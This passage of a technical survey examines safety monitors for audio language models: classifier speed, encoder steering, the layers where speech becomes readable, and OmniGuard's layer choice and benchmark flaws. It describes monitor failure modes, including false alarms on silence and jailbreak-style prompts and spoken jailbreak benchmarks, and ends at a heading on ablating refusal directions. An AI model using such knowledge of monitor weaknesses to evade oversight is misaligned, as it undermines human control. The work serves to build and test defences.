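*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* makes a more direct comparison by running one classifier with and without access to the audio at test time. Access to the audio reduced false alarms when speakers mentioned a demographic group, and eliminated them on clips that annotators found too ambiguous to label. Audio wasn't necessary for the second result, since Detoxify, a text-only system, also produced no false alarms on the ambiguous clips. Correcting the transcripts hardly reduced the text-based systems' false alarms on group mentions, so transcription errors were not the main cause. However, the classifier with audio had the lowest F1 score of the four systems tested.

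*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) uses audio only for cues that a transcript leaves out. A frozen speaker-recognition encoder feeds a small classifier that detects features such as a child's voice or gunfire, while a language model evaluates a Whisper transcript. Rules then combine the results, for example to identify sexual content spoken in a child's voice. The system takes 1.42 seconds per clip, so it loses much of the speed that makes encoder monitors attractive.

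### Fast classifiers and early decisions

Ranjan and colleagues measured VoiceSHIELD-Small's speed on three kinds of hardware.

| Hardware | Classification | Classification and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, a fast GPU | 45–60 ms | 180–220 ms |
| RTX A4000, a mid-range GPU | 90–120 ms | 280–350 ms |
| Apple M2 Pro CPU | 250–300 ms | 600–700 ms |

They estimate that a text classifier would add another 50 to 100 milliseconds after transcription. Skipping both transcription and text classification therefore saves about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on a GPU, which is noticeable in conversation. Roblox reported in 2024 that its fastest model takes 50 milliseconds per second of audio, or about 0.75 seconds for a full 15-second window. It chose that window because 75% of utterances are shorter.

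These figures exclude the time spent waiting for the speaker to finish. To stop a request partway through, a monitor would have to classify the unfinished recording repeatedly. Checking an eight-second request every half second would require 16 passes and less than a second of total computation on the fastest GPU. But if each check had VoiceSHIELD-Small's measured false-positive rate, up to 2.5% of harmless requests would trigger an alarm at some point.

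Little evidence shows how much speech a monitor must process to detect harmful intent. The closest measurements come from language models' written answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) finds that after 30% of an answer, five classifiers reach about 85% to 95% of their full-answer performance, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The purpose of a spoken request may become clear later than that. "How can I make a fake bank statement?" sounds harmless until the word "fake", and in other requests the decisive word comes last.

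Very short clips are hard to classify. Two of VoiceSHIELD-Small's seven misses were clips shorter than two seconds, and Liu and colleagues discarded training clips shorter than one second because they contained too little meaning to judge. A better test would cut the same requests at several points before encoding them and measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate over the whole request.

### Steering Whisper away from invented transcripts

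Researchers have also changed a speech encoder's activations to influence its output, but to address a different problem. Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences from recordings that contain no speech, so a monitor that reads the transcript would classify words that nobody said. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) counts such a recording as a hallucination if Whisper's own filter accepts it as speech.

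They first steered along the difference between the mean vectors of hallucinated and correctly rejected recordings. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector using a few active features from a large set. They changed the 10 or 25 features that best predicted hallucination, then converted the result back into an encoder vector.

| Model | Steering | Hallucination rate | English word error rate | Chinese character error rate |
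|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Small | Mean difference, last layer | 65.6% | 3.5% | 32.3% |
| Small | Sparse features, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| Large-v3 | None | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Large-v3 | Mean difference, last layer | 82.4% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Large-v3 | Sparse features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.7% | 59.9% |

Steering an encoder can therefore change how later parts of the model behave. It severely degrades performance on Chinese, probably because the sparse autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech. The effect also depends on the layer. Changing sparse features at layer 1 of the small model almost eliminated hallucinations but raised the English word error rate above 100%, which makes the transcripts useless.

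The results also show that decodability can be a poor predictor of the effect of steering. In Whisper large-v3, linear classifiers separated the two kinds of recording about equally well using ordinary activations (average AUROC of 0.77 across layers) or sparse features (0.80). But steering along the mean difference barely reduced hallucinations, while steering the sparse features removed most of them.

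Steering would be harder to use for harmful requests than for recordings without speech. Whisper has a built-in way to mark a recording as containing no speech, so steering can make that output more likely. A speech encoder has no similar output for a harmful request, because refusal happens in the backbone. Steering the encoder would have to alter the request's representation so that the backbone refuses it, without changing the words so much that the backbone answers a different request.

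## Where speech turns into text-like content inside language models

A backbone usually learns from text to refuse harmful requests. That training is most likely to carry over to speech if the backbone represents spoken requests much like typed ones, so the layers where it does so are a natural place to look for harmful intent. Several 2026 studies traced where sounds, words and commands become readable in a language model's layers. None of them tested harmful requests, so applying their findings to harm is an extrapolation.

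### Three ways to read a word from a hidden vector

Suppose a user says "fake", and a researcher wants to know whether a vector halfway up the backbone identifies that word. One option is the logit lens, which takes the final layer's conversion from vectors to token scores and applies it to an earlier layer. For the vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, it gives each token $x$ the probability

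$$p^{(\ell)}(x\mid i)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)_x,$$

where Norm is the model's final normalisation step and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that produces one score per token. If "fake" ranks near the top, the layer already represents the word in the model's output format. The method needs no training, but it misses words that a layer represents in any other way.

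The logit lens misses the most in early layers, whose vectors are furthest from the output format. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduces an alternative for models that process images. Its method, the latent lens, compares a vector with the vectors the same language model produces for words in ordinary sentences, and returns the closest matches. Across 15 models, an AI judge could connect 68% of image vectors to the picture using the latent lens, but only 24% using the logit lens. If the logit lens first shows spoken words at layer 20, they may therefore have been present much earlier.

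A linear probe can detect a word even if the word's vector resembles neither the output format nor the model's representation of text. That makes it the most similar of the three to a harm monitor, which is usually also a trained classifier.

### Implicit transcription in interleaved models

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) applies all three methods to models trained on sentences that switch between text and speech. "The monkey climbed" might appear as text, the next few words as speech tokens, and "tree" as text again. Each speech token stands for one of 500 k-means clusters of frames from a HuBERT-style encoder. The model learns only to predict the next token, and each word in a sequence appears in just one form, so the model never has to transcribe speech.

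The researchers first added up the logit-lens probabilities of all text tokens and of all speech tokens at each layer. In a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, speech tokens dominated in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 3 to 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28, where the model prepares its next speech token. The text vocabulary is much larger, which could inflate its share, but the pattern remained when the researchers counted only the 200 most probable tokens.

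A shift towards text tokens doesn't show that the tokens match the spoken words, so Sternberg and colleagues checked whether each spoken word was among the top ten candidates at any layer and any position within the word.

| Method | Synthetic prompts | Natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% |

They call this implicit transcription. Their scoring is lenient, because a typical word covers six positions and so has about 170 chances across 28 layers to reach the top ten. But other words of similar frequency, given the same chances, reached it only 6% to 15% of the time with the latent lens and 8% to 9% with the probe. So lenient scoring explains only a small part of the result.

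Word recovery depends heavily on position. With the logit lens, recovery on the synthetic prompts falls to 34% if only the last position of each word is counted, and to 9% if only the first is. A word that can be recovered at a given layer usually appears at no more than two positions there, so a harm monitor that averages over every position could dilute the signal.

The logit lens reading can also change as the speaker pronounces a word. It shows "why" before "white" and "pack" before "Pakistan". For "lime" it shows "lie" and then, wrongly, "line". "Kiln" might likewise briefly appear as "kill", so a monitor that runs during speech should not raise an alarm based on a single position.

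Some words become readable even though nobody said them. For example, "London" becomes readable during the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is". In the same model, the correct answer was among the top ten candidates for 42% of such prompts. A harm probe might similarly react to a likely ending of a request before the speaker reaches it.

A harm probe that relies on vocabulary should start to work in this model somewhere after layer 2. It should work best in the later middle layers, where the spoken word is easiest to recover, and worse near the output, where the word becomes much harder to recover. The results are weaker evidence about when a probe could tell who wants to do what to whom, because Sternberg and colleagues tested individual words.

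### Which training produces text-like speech

To find out where implicit transcription comes from, the researchers trained versions of the Llama model that differed in their starting weights and training data. The table gives the share of spoken words that the logit lens recovered on synthetic prompts.

| Starting weights | Training data | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text and one-third interleaved | 48.8% |
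| Text model | Speech, text and two-thirds interleaved | 49.1% |
| Text model | Speech, text and five-sixths interleaved | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, no interleaving | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random | Speech, text and one-third interleaved | 2.2% |
| Random | Speech and text, no interleaving | 5.8% |

Strong transcription appeared only in models that had both text pretraining and interleaved data. Even with both, transcription almost vanished when interleaved data made up five-sixths of the mix. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving leaves the model with too little uninterrupted speech and text.

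This comparison used only the logit lens. A low score means that the model doesn't represent speech in its text output format, but a linear probe might still recover the words. The training recipe may therefore matter less for a harm monitor than for the model's own refusals, because a monitor can learn whatever format the model uses, while refusals depend on training with text. This is worth testing because a model could contain a readable signal of harm and still fail to refuse.

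Across a larger set of models, those with more implicit transcription also more often preferred true spoken statements to false ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This might be simply because better-trained models do well on both measures. The researchers did not intervene on the text-like vectors, so they make no causal claim.

### Gemma-4-12B, a model with no speech encoder

In a model with a separate encoder, much of the conversion from sound to words happens before the backbone's first layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma-4-12B has no such encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each and projects each chunk directly into the language model's input space (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Only the language model's 48 layers combine information from different chunks.

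In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the projected input, which they call layer 0, and on the output of every layer. They used 4,620 recordings from TIMIT, a set of read sentences with hand-marked phone and word boundaries. They supplied no written prompt because the model could have mixed information from it into the audio vectors.

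| Property | Best layer | Layers within 5% of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | 3–4 |
| Loudness | 5 | 2–7 |
| Speaker | 6 | 3–8 |
| Speaker's gender | 8 | 1–33 |
| Phone | 11 | 8–11 |
| Start of a word | 11 | 8–12 |

The pitch probe explained none of the variation in pitch at layer 0 but 93% by layer 4. Phone identity developed more slowly. The F1 score averaged over 57 phones rose from 0.04 at layer 0 to 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48.

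Rahul and colleagues repeated every probe at every layer with shuffled labels, keeping the samples, data splits and training procedure the same. A difference between the real and shuffled curves therefore could not come from one layer having easier test data. With shuffled labels, the phone probe scored only about 0.016. For every property except speaker identity, they also tested the probes on speakers who were not in the training data. These checks make it unlikely that the peak at layer 11 comes from the probe memorising its data.

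The study did not probe word identity or meaning. Phone scores may fall after layer 11 because the model is replacing sounds with words, or because it is discarding details it no longer uses. The fall does not establish that harmful intent becomes readable as phone information fades, or that the two fade together.

Some independent evidence suggests a change around layer 12. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-12B the same recordings with different written prompts and images. The audio vectors hardly differed across these prompts and images up to layer 12, then diverged steadily. When the researchers processed audio, images and text separately through the early layers and combined them only afterwards, accuracy did not fall on questions that required all three. They conclude that the early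 layers act as an encoder the model has learned for itself.

For Gemma-4-12B, these results suggest that a harm probe relying on the speaker's voice could succeed by layer 3. A probe relying on vocabulary would probably need layer 8 or later, because phones are hard to read from earlier layers. A probe for intent might need a layer beyond 12, but no measurement sets an upper limit.

Layer 0 is an unusually clean control. Its projection is linear, so averaging the projected chunks is the same as projecting the average chunk. Because a waveform swings above and below zero, that average contains almost no information about the words. If a probe on averaged layer-0 vectors could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the likely cause would be a flaw in the recordings.

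### Layers 7 to 14 in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a speaker asks for, which is closer to harmful intent than phones or single words. The researchers examined two models, each with 28 backbone layers (numbered 0 to 27), and averaged the audio vectors at each layer.

Probes for the speaker's age, gender and emotion worked well in layers 0 to 6, but their accuracy dropped at layer 7 and eventually approached chance. Probes for intent had low accuracy up to layer 6, improved sharply at layer 7 and declined clearly from layer 15. The researchers therefore call layers 0 to 6 paralinguistic, meaning they represent how someone speaks, and layers 7 to 14 semantic.

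The intent probe used Fluent Speech Commands, the dataset on which a classifier can score 100% from word counts alone. Yang and colleagues made the task harder by training on a random 1% of the recordings and removing every phrase in that sample from the test set. They repeated this five times.

The probe could still rely on individual words. A 1% sample contains about 300 recordings. If every phrase had a similar number of recordings, the sample would include about 70% of the dataset's 248 phrases and leave only about 75 for testing. Most words in those 75 would probably appear in training too. Yang and colleagues don't report a word-count baseline, so the rise at layer 7 could mean that words become easier to read from an average, without any understanding of how they relate.

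Their second test compared opposite commands, such as switching a bathroom light on and off. At each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=C^{(\ell)}-C'^{(\ell)},$$

where $C$ is the average cosine similarity between recordings with the same intent and $C'$ is the average between recordings with opposite intents. The difference jumped at layer 7 and stayed high through layer 14. This test doesn't fully separate intent from wording either. Recordings with the same intent often contain exactly the same phrase, while opposite commands always differ by at least one word. A layer that distinguishes "on" from "off" and ignores the speaker would produce a large difference.

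A third test gives better evidence that the model represents meaning. The researchers added a statement of age to requests that are safe for adults but risky for children, such as how to repair a lamp, and used one synthetic voice for every version. Similarity between "I'm six years old" and "I'm seven years old" stayed high throughout the model, as it did between 29 and 30. Similarity between a child's age and an adult's age dropped at layer 7 and reached a low point at layer 14. All of these pairs differ in their number words, so a change of words alone can't easily explain why only the child-adult pairs separated.

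Recordings of the same request in a child's voice and an adult's voice became more similar across these layers. Correspondingly, when a child's voice asked 70 such questions, Qwen2.5-Omni adapted its answer to a child only 7% of the time and Kimi-Audio 4%. Fine-tuning layers 0 to 14 on other examples in which the answer should depend on the voice raised these rates to 97% and 99%.

This study suggests that, for ordinary harmful requests, a probe on averaged vectors should improve sharply at layer 7 in both models. Layers 7 to 14 could be a poor choice for requests that are harmful only because of who is speaking, and a monitor might have to combine those layers with an earlier one. Some harm may also be readable before layer 7. A probe trained on 300 recordings finds only prominent patterns, and one trained on many more might find intent in earlier layers.

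Later layers may look useful for detecting harm because they already encode the start of the model's reply. Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position of the input and measured how often its top three tokens included the one the model eventually chose. In Kimi-Audio, this rate was zero before layer 19, rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed steadily from layer 21. A harm probe that reads the last position at layer 22 could therefore be detecting the opening of a refusal.

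### Whether models use the text-like content

The probes show that words and commands are readable, and two other studies tested whether models rely on such content. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) estimated directions that predict the words of a recording in two audio language models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, then erased those directions at nine layers while the models answered. Accuracy at identifying a news story's topic fell from 83% to 0% in Ultravox and from 81% to 0% in Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 79% in Ultravox and 74% in Qwen2-Audio.

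The collapse is so complete that it is hard to interpret. Accuracy on classifying statements as positive or negative also fell to 0%, although guessing would give about 50%, so the models must have stopped giving valid answers. Billa erased the directions while the models were generating text as well as while they were processing speech, which may have damaged their ability to produce text.

In another test, he used the logit lens to decode text at the audio positions in Ultravox's last layer, then gave that rough text to a separate copy of Ultravox's backbone. The copy nearly always agreed with Ultravox on news topics, but its accuracy on sentiment was 51%, compared with 84% for Ultravox. A few key words are enough to recognise a topic, but sentiment often depends on a "not" that is missing from the rough text. A harm monitor that relies on this text might identify the subject of a request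 but not whether the speaker wants to cause harm or prevent it.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, studied Qwen3-Omni, which has 48 backbone layers. They kept the written question the same and replaced the recording with silence or a different recording. From about 12% of the model's depth, the logit lens favoured the correct answer more with the real recording than with silence, and the gap was largest in layers 17 to 38.

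Fan and colleagues also selected ten recordings that the model answered correctly with the sound intact but incorrectly with it blanked out. Copying the original audio vectors back into layers 17 to 38 restored the right answer for nine of the ten, while copying them into the last fifth of the layers restored none. By then the model had moved the information needed for the answer to other positions, so steering the audio positions that late would probably have little effect. The sample is small, and Fan and colleagues list refusals as something still to test.

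Reading these vectors with a list of English words would also miss much of their content, because 38.5% of Qwen3-Omni's top readings at audio positions were Chinese even when the input was English.

### Why a layer number does not carry over

Intent becomes readable at layer 7 in Qwen2.5-Omni. In Gemma-4-12B, layer 7 comes just after the layer that best identifies the speaker and before the layer that best identifies phones. A Gemma-4-12B monitor set to layer 7 because of the Qwen result would read a layer that is particularly good at separating voices.

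Using relative depth doesn't solve the problem. Layer 7 of 28 is 25% of the way through Qwen2.5-Omni, and layer 11 of 48 is 23% of the way through Gemma-4-12B. At about the same relative depth, commands are readable in one model and phones in the other.

Much of the difference comes from processing before the backbone. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes an input that combines features from Whisper with discrete tokens from a tokenizer based on a speech recogniser. Kimi-Audio's first backbone layer therefore receives the output of networks that have already learned to transcribe speech, while Gemma's receives little more than a waveform. The close agreement between Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni suggests that models built like them may give similar results, but it is weak evidence about other designs.

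Even models with separate encoders can differ greatly. Billa trained probes to recover transcript characters from the backbones of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, and compared the probes with the logit lens. The probe columns below give the share of characters recovered, and the logit-lens columns give the share of decoded tokens that occur in the transcript.

| Backbone layer | Qwen2-Audio, probe | Ultravox, probe | Qwen2-Audio, logit lens | Ultravox, logit lens |
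|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 51% | 7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 24 | 43% | 11% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| 31 | 29% | 20% | 21.8% | 34.2% |

A probe that decodes characters frame by frame can already recover half the text when speech enters Qwen2-Audio's backbone, whereas in Ultravox readable text builds up across the layers. With the logit lens, words appear in both models only from about layer 20. A vocabulary-based harm probe might work at layer 0 in Qwen2-Audio but need much higher layers in Ultravox. Ultravox's lower layers may still contain words spread over several frames, which the frame-by-frame character probe would miss.

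Models without encoders also differ from one another. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines, has no transition like Gemma's at layer 12. Harwath and colleagues found that changing the prompt or image barely affected Inkling-Small's audio vectors until the last of its 42 layers.

The range can also shift within a single model. When Fan and colleagues repeated their silence test on Qwen2.5-Omni, the gap was large in the middle band, roughly layers 10 to 22, which extends well beyond the semantic range of layers 7 to 14. Fan and colleagues took the best reading at any audio position, while Yang and colleagues averaged all positions, and the two studies used different tasks.

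A developer working with a new model can more safely reuse the method for finding a layer than the layer number itself. The developer could run probes for voice, words and intent on the new model, using the same readout as the planned monitor, which would show at which layer each becomes readable. OMNIGUARD uses a related approach, choosing its layer by comparing the model's vectors for matching speech and text.

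## OmniGuard: choosing a monitor's layer by matching speech to text

OmniGuard chooses a layer without using examples of harm. Verma and colleagues start from the idea that safety training often fails on unusual inputs, such as rare languages or speech, even when the model understands them. They therefore look for a layer that represents the same content similarly whether it arrives as text or sound, and train a harm classifier on that layer.

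Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) renamed OmniGuard in the conference version, *MULTIGUARD*. *OMNIGUARD: Unified Omni-Modal Guardrails with Deliberate Reasoning* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated system with the same name, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned to write out a safety judgement with reasons.

### The U-Score

Verma and colleagues call their measure of agreement the Universality Score, or U-Score. Suppose there are $N$ recordings with transcripts. At a given layer, let $\bar a_i$ be the average vector over all tokens of recording $i$, and $\bar t_i$ the average over its transcript. Then

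$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(\bar t_i,\bar a_i)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\bar t_i,\bar a_j).$$

The first term is the mean similarity of matching pairs, and the second is the mean similarity of mismatched ones. An invented example has two recordings, one about renewing a passport and one about baking bread.

| Recording and transcript | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Passport, passport | 0.95 | 0.70 |
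| Bread, bread | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Passport, bread | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Bread, passport | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| U-Score | 0.94 − 0.91 = 0.03 | 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40 |

OmniGuard would choose layer B because a recording there is much more similar to its own transcript than to the other transcript. Matching pairs are more similar at layer A, but mismatched pairs are too.

For speech, Verma and colleagues ran 636 recordings of general instructions and their transcripts through LLaMA-Omni 8B, a speech model built on Llama 3.1. The recordings came from VoiceBench, a benchmark for voice assistants. The U-Score was highest in layers 20 to 23 of 32, with a peak at layer 21. Using the same procedure, they selected layer 57 of 81 in Llama 3.3 70B for matching English to other languages, and layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B for matching images to captions.

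### Turning text labels into a speech classifier

The training set consists of 2,800 English examples from Aegis, a text safety dataset, half of them harmful. Kokoro, a small open text-to-speech model, converts them to speech, and each recording keeps the label of its text. LLaMA-Omni stays unchanged. A network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units, takes LLaMA-Omni's average layer-21 vector and predicts whether the request is harmful.

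LLaMA-Omni's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so this network has about 2.2 million weights, or roughly 800 per training example, whereas a linear probe would have 4,097 in total. Like VoiceSHIELD-Small's classifier, the network is non-linear, so its accuracy doesn't show that harm is linearly decodable at layer 21. Harm may well be linearly decodable there, but Verma and colleagues report neither a linear probe on the same vectors nor a control with shuffled labels. The network is unlikely to be detecting an upcoming refusal, because LLaMA-Omni hardly ever refuses.

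### What the 93% accuracy measures

Verma and colleagues report 93.09% accuracy on speech, the unweighted average of nine scores. They also give English text results for six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | OmniGuard, speech | OmniGuard, text | Llama Guard 3, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAH | 91.1% | – | – |
| SafeBench (M) | 94.4% | – | – |
| SafeBench (F) | 93.8% | – | – |
| HarmBench | 96.0% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
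| Forbidden Questions | 90.4% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| SaladBench | 94.2% | 90.2% | 67.0% |
| Jigsaw toxicity | 82.0% | 93.2% | 72.2% |
| AdvBench | 98.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% |

On those six, OmniGuard averages 93.1% for speech and 92.0% for text, compared with 85.4% for Llama Guard 3. These figures don't isolate the effect of using speech, because the text version uses a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Verma and colleagues trained it on 37 languages. Llama Guard 3 received the original text, so the comparison leaves out any errors a speech recogniser would make.

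A bigger problem is that most of these benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, lists AIAH, SafeBench, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AdvBench as entirely unsafe. Accuracy on such a set is the same as recall, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

Forbidden Questions and SaladBench also appear to contain only harmful items. In Verma and colleagues' multilingual text tests, one baseline flagged almost nothing, so its score on each benchmark should roughly match the share of harmless items. It scored at most 0.11% on these two benchmarks, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AdvBench, but 48.6% on Jigsaw. Jigsaw is therefore probably the only one of the nine speech tests that includes harmless items, which make up about half of it.

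Jigsaw is also where the speech classifier does worst, with 82% accuracy, 11 points below the text version. If it caught 94% of the toxic Jigsaw comments, about its average on the other benchmarks, it would have to have flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. But Jigsaw consists of online comments rather than requests to an assistant, so the classifier may instead have missed more of the toxic ones. Verma and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately.

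Kokoro generated the speech for training and for at least five of the nine tests. Harmful and harmless requests both have its sound, so that sound is not an obvious cue to harm, but these tests don't cover other voices. AIAH comes with its own recordings, and recall there is still 91%. This is only partly reassuring, because an unfamiliar voice could raise the scores of all requests, and a test without harmless recordings would miss the false alarms.

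All of the Kokoro recordings are also word-for-word readings of written prompts. Results on such clips may reflect how the model processes the text once it has in effect transcribed the audio, a limitation Foo and Lee also note in their own data.

### Does agreement show where to read harm?

Verma and colleagues tested their choice of layer only on text. They trained the classifier on four layers of Llama 3.3 70B and measured its accuracy on four multilingual or non-English toxicity datasets.

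| Layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1% |
| 57, highest U-Score | 73.4% |
| 75 | 67.0% |
| Last | 58.1% |

(These averages come from the individual dataset scores. The averages printed in the paper for the other three layers are up to 1.2 points higher.)

Layer 57 is clearly better than the alternatives, but the nearest alternative is 18 layers away, so a crude rule such as "use a layer about two-thirds of the way up" might have done equally well.

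The U-Score also suits the text experiment better than the speech one. A multilingual classifier has to apply what it learns from some languages to others, so it should help if requests have similar vectors across languages. OmniGuard averaged 81.9% on languages left out of training, compared with 84.9% across all 73 languages, although most of those tests also measure only recall. The speech classifier is both trained and tested on speech, so it doesn't need spoken and written requests to have similar vectors. Training on text and testing on speech would show whether the U-Score finds a layer that allows transfer between the two, but Verma and colleagues report no such test.

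A high U-Score doesn't guarantee that a layer represents harmful intent. The instructions used to compute the score cover many subjects, so a layer could score high by matching recordings to transcripts on topic or vocabulary alone. Such a layer could produce the same vector for a request for help with an attack and a plea for protection that uses the same words.

Nor does a low score mean that harm is unreadable. Suppose a layer represents speech exactly as it represents text, except that a rotation $R$ moves the speech vectors into dimensions that text doesn't use. Every cosine between speech and text is then zero, and so is the U-Score. Yet if weights $w$ detect harm in a text vector $t$, the weights $Rw$ work just as well on the speech vector $Rt$:

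$$(Rw)^{\top}(Rt)=w^{\top}R^{\top}Rt=w^{\top}t.$$

The pattern is less clear in real models, but Billa found something similar in the early layers of Qwen2-Audio, where a probe could decode text that the logit lens did not reveal.

Later work partly supports the idea that speech and text representations converge in the middle layers. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026), researchers trained a speech model to bring its vectors closer to the transcript's. Using a layer halfway up as the target improved task performance by 7.4 points, compared with 4.4 points for a layer three-quarters of the way up and 1.7 for one a quarter of the way up. Using the input embeddings made performance slightly worse. But the pattern depends on the model and the measure. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in Phi-4-Multimodal,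 the plain cosine similarity between matching speech and text falls with depth. A designer who used this measure without subtracting the similarity of mismatched pairs would choose one of the lowest layers.

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, compared speech and text layers in four models, including LLaMA-Omni. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors with the pattern within another. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text matched across a broad middle band, where one speech layer matched about six text layers almost equally well. The match was weak in Qwen2-Audio, but the U-Score would still select a layer there because it always has a maximum. Designers should therefore consider the peak's height and width as well as its position.

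The same study found that agreement in the middle layers didn't make the model treat speech and text alike in later layers. Hsu and colleagues collected 233 reasoning questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly from text but not from speech. Over the last six layers, the correct answer's lead in probability over its closest competitor was 0.14 larger with text than with speech. Similarly, a model might represent a harmful request alike in both forms at layer 21 but refuse only the typed one. A monitor at that layer could still catch the spoken request, but agreement alone is no reason to expect steering there to work.

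Other methods choose a layer more directly. *MMAligner* (2026) uses the layer where safe text prompts and refused unsafe ones are least similar. That rule takes harm into account, but it may favour layers that encode refusal, and it doesn't use speech. Liao and colleagues fit a harm probe to audio inputs at every layer. Verma and colleagues could have done the same, because they had labelled synthetic speech by the time they trained their classifier. Comparing all 32 layers on held-out recordings would have shown whether layer 21 was the best layer for detecting harm.

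### A 2026 version that flags silence

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for their benchmark. They also prompted the same model, without a classifier, to judge whether each input was safe. The table shows the percentage of inputs that each approach flagged.

| Input | Rebuilt classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech, AIAH | 82% | 88% |
| Harmful speech, SafeBench | 100% | 88% |
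| Spoken jailbreaks, AJailBench | 100% | 55% |
| Harmless speech, VoiceBench | 2% | 5% |
| Harmless speech with a jailbreak-style written prompt | 59% | 16% |
| Silence with a written prompt | 84% | 1% |

The classifier performed well in the first four rows, but its false alarms rose from 2% to 59% in the fifth. The harmless speech in that row also comes from VoiceBench. Wang and colleagues changed only the accompanying text, using harmless instructions common in jailbreaks, such as a request to generate detailed steps for the question in the audio. For the last row, they replaced the recordings in AIAH and AJailBench with silent clips of the same length, and the classifier still flagged most of them.

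This suggests that the rebuilt classifier relies heavily on the written prompt or on another feature of the input format. Averaging over all tokens could contribute, since the prompt's tokens then affect the vector even when the audio is empty. The classifier's perfect recall on AJailBench is therefore weak evidence that it recognises harmful speech.

These results show that the basic method can fail in a way that tests of recall would not reveal. The original OmniGuard may not share this flaw, because the rebuilt version uses a different model and may differ in training data. Zhu and colleagues' unrelated guard model, also based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, flagged none of the silent clips and only 2% of the harmless recordings with jailbreak-style prompts, but it caught only 60% of AJailBench.

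### Building a monitor with few recordings

The synthetic speech is probably the most useful part of OmniGuard for a developer who has labelled text but few recordings. It turns an existing text dataset into training data for a speech monitor, so the real recordings can be kept for testing. The test recordings should include harmless requests that contain alarming words, and a silent clip is an easy extra check. Using several synthesisers and reserving one for testing would show how much the classifier depends on a particular voice.

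A developer with labelled synthetic speech can choose the layer by directly measuring how well a classifier detects harm at each one. The U-Score is still useful for shortlisting layers, especially when no good synthesiser exists for a language. In that case, the developer could use unlabelled recordings with transcripts to find a layer where speech and text have similar representations, train the classifier on text at that layer, and test it on the few labelled recordings available.

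A few real examples might also help the classifier adapt. In one text experiment, Verma and colleagues disguised requests as Python code, and OmniGuard's accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 100% with fewer than five training examples. However, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Jigsaw, so the classifier may have learned to tell the two datasets apart.

OmniGuard's clearest advantage is speed. On AdvBench text, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 87.25 seconds for Llama Guard 3 and 4.85 seconds for DuoGuard, the fastest separate guard model, hence the claim that OmniGuard is about 120 times faster than DuoGuard. The 0.04 seconds covers only the small classifier and assumes the assistant has already computed the vectors. A developer who had to run LLaMA-Omni just for monitoring would lose most of the benefit, and one whose assistant is available only through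 a company's API could not read its vectors. Transcribing the request and passing it to a text classifier, as Kang and colleagues do for spoken words, is slower but works in both cases and uses the text labels unchanged.

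## Ablating the refusal direction in five audio models

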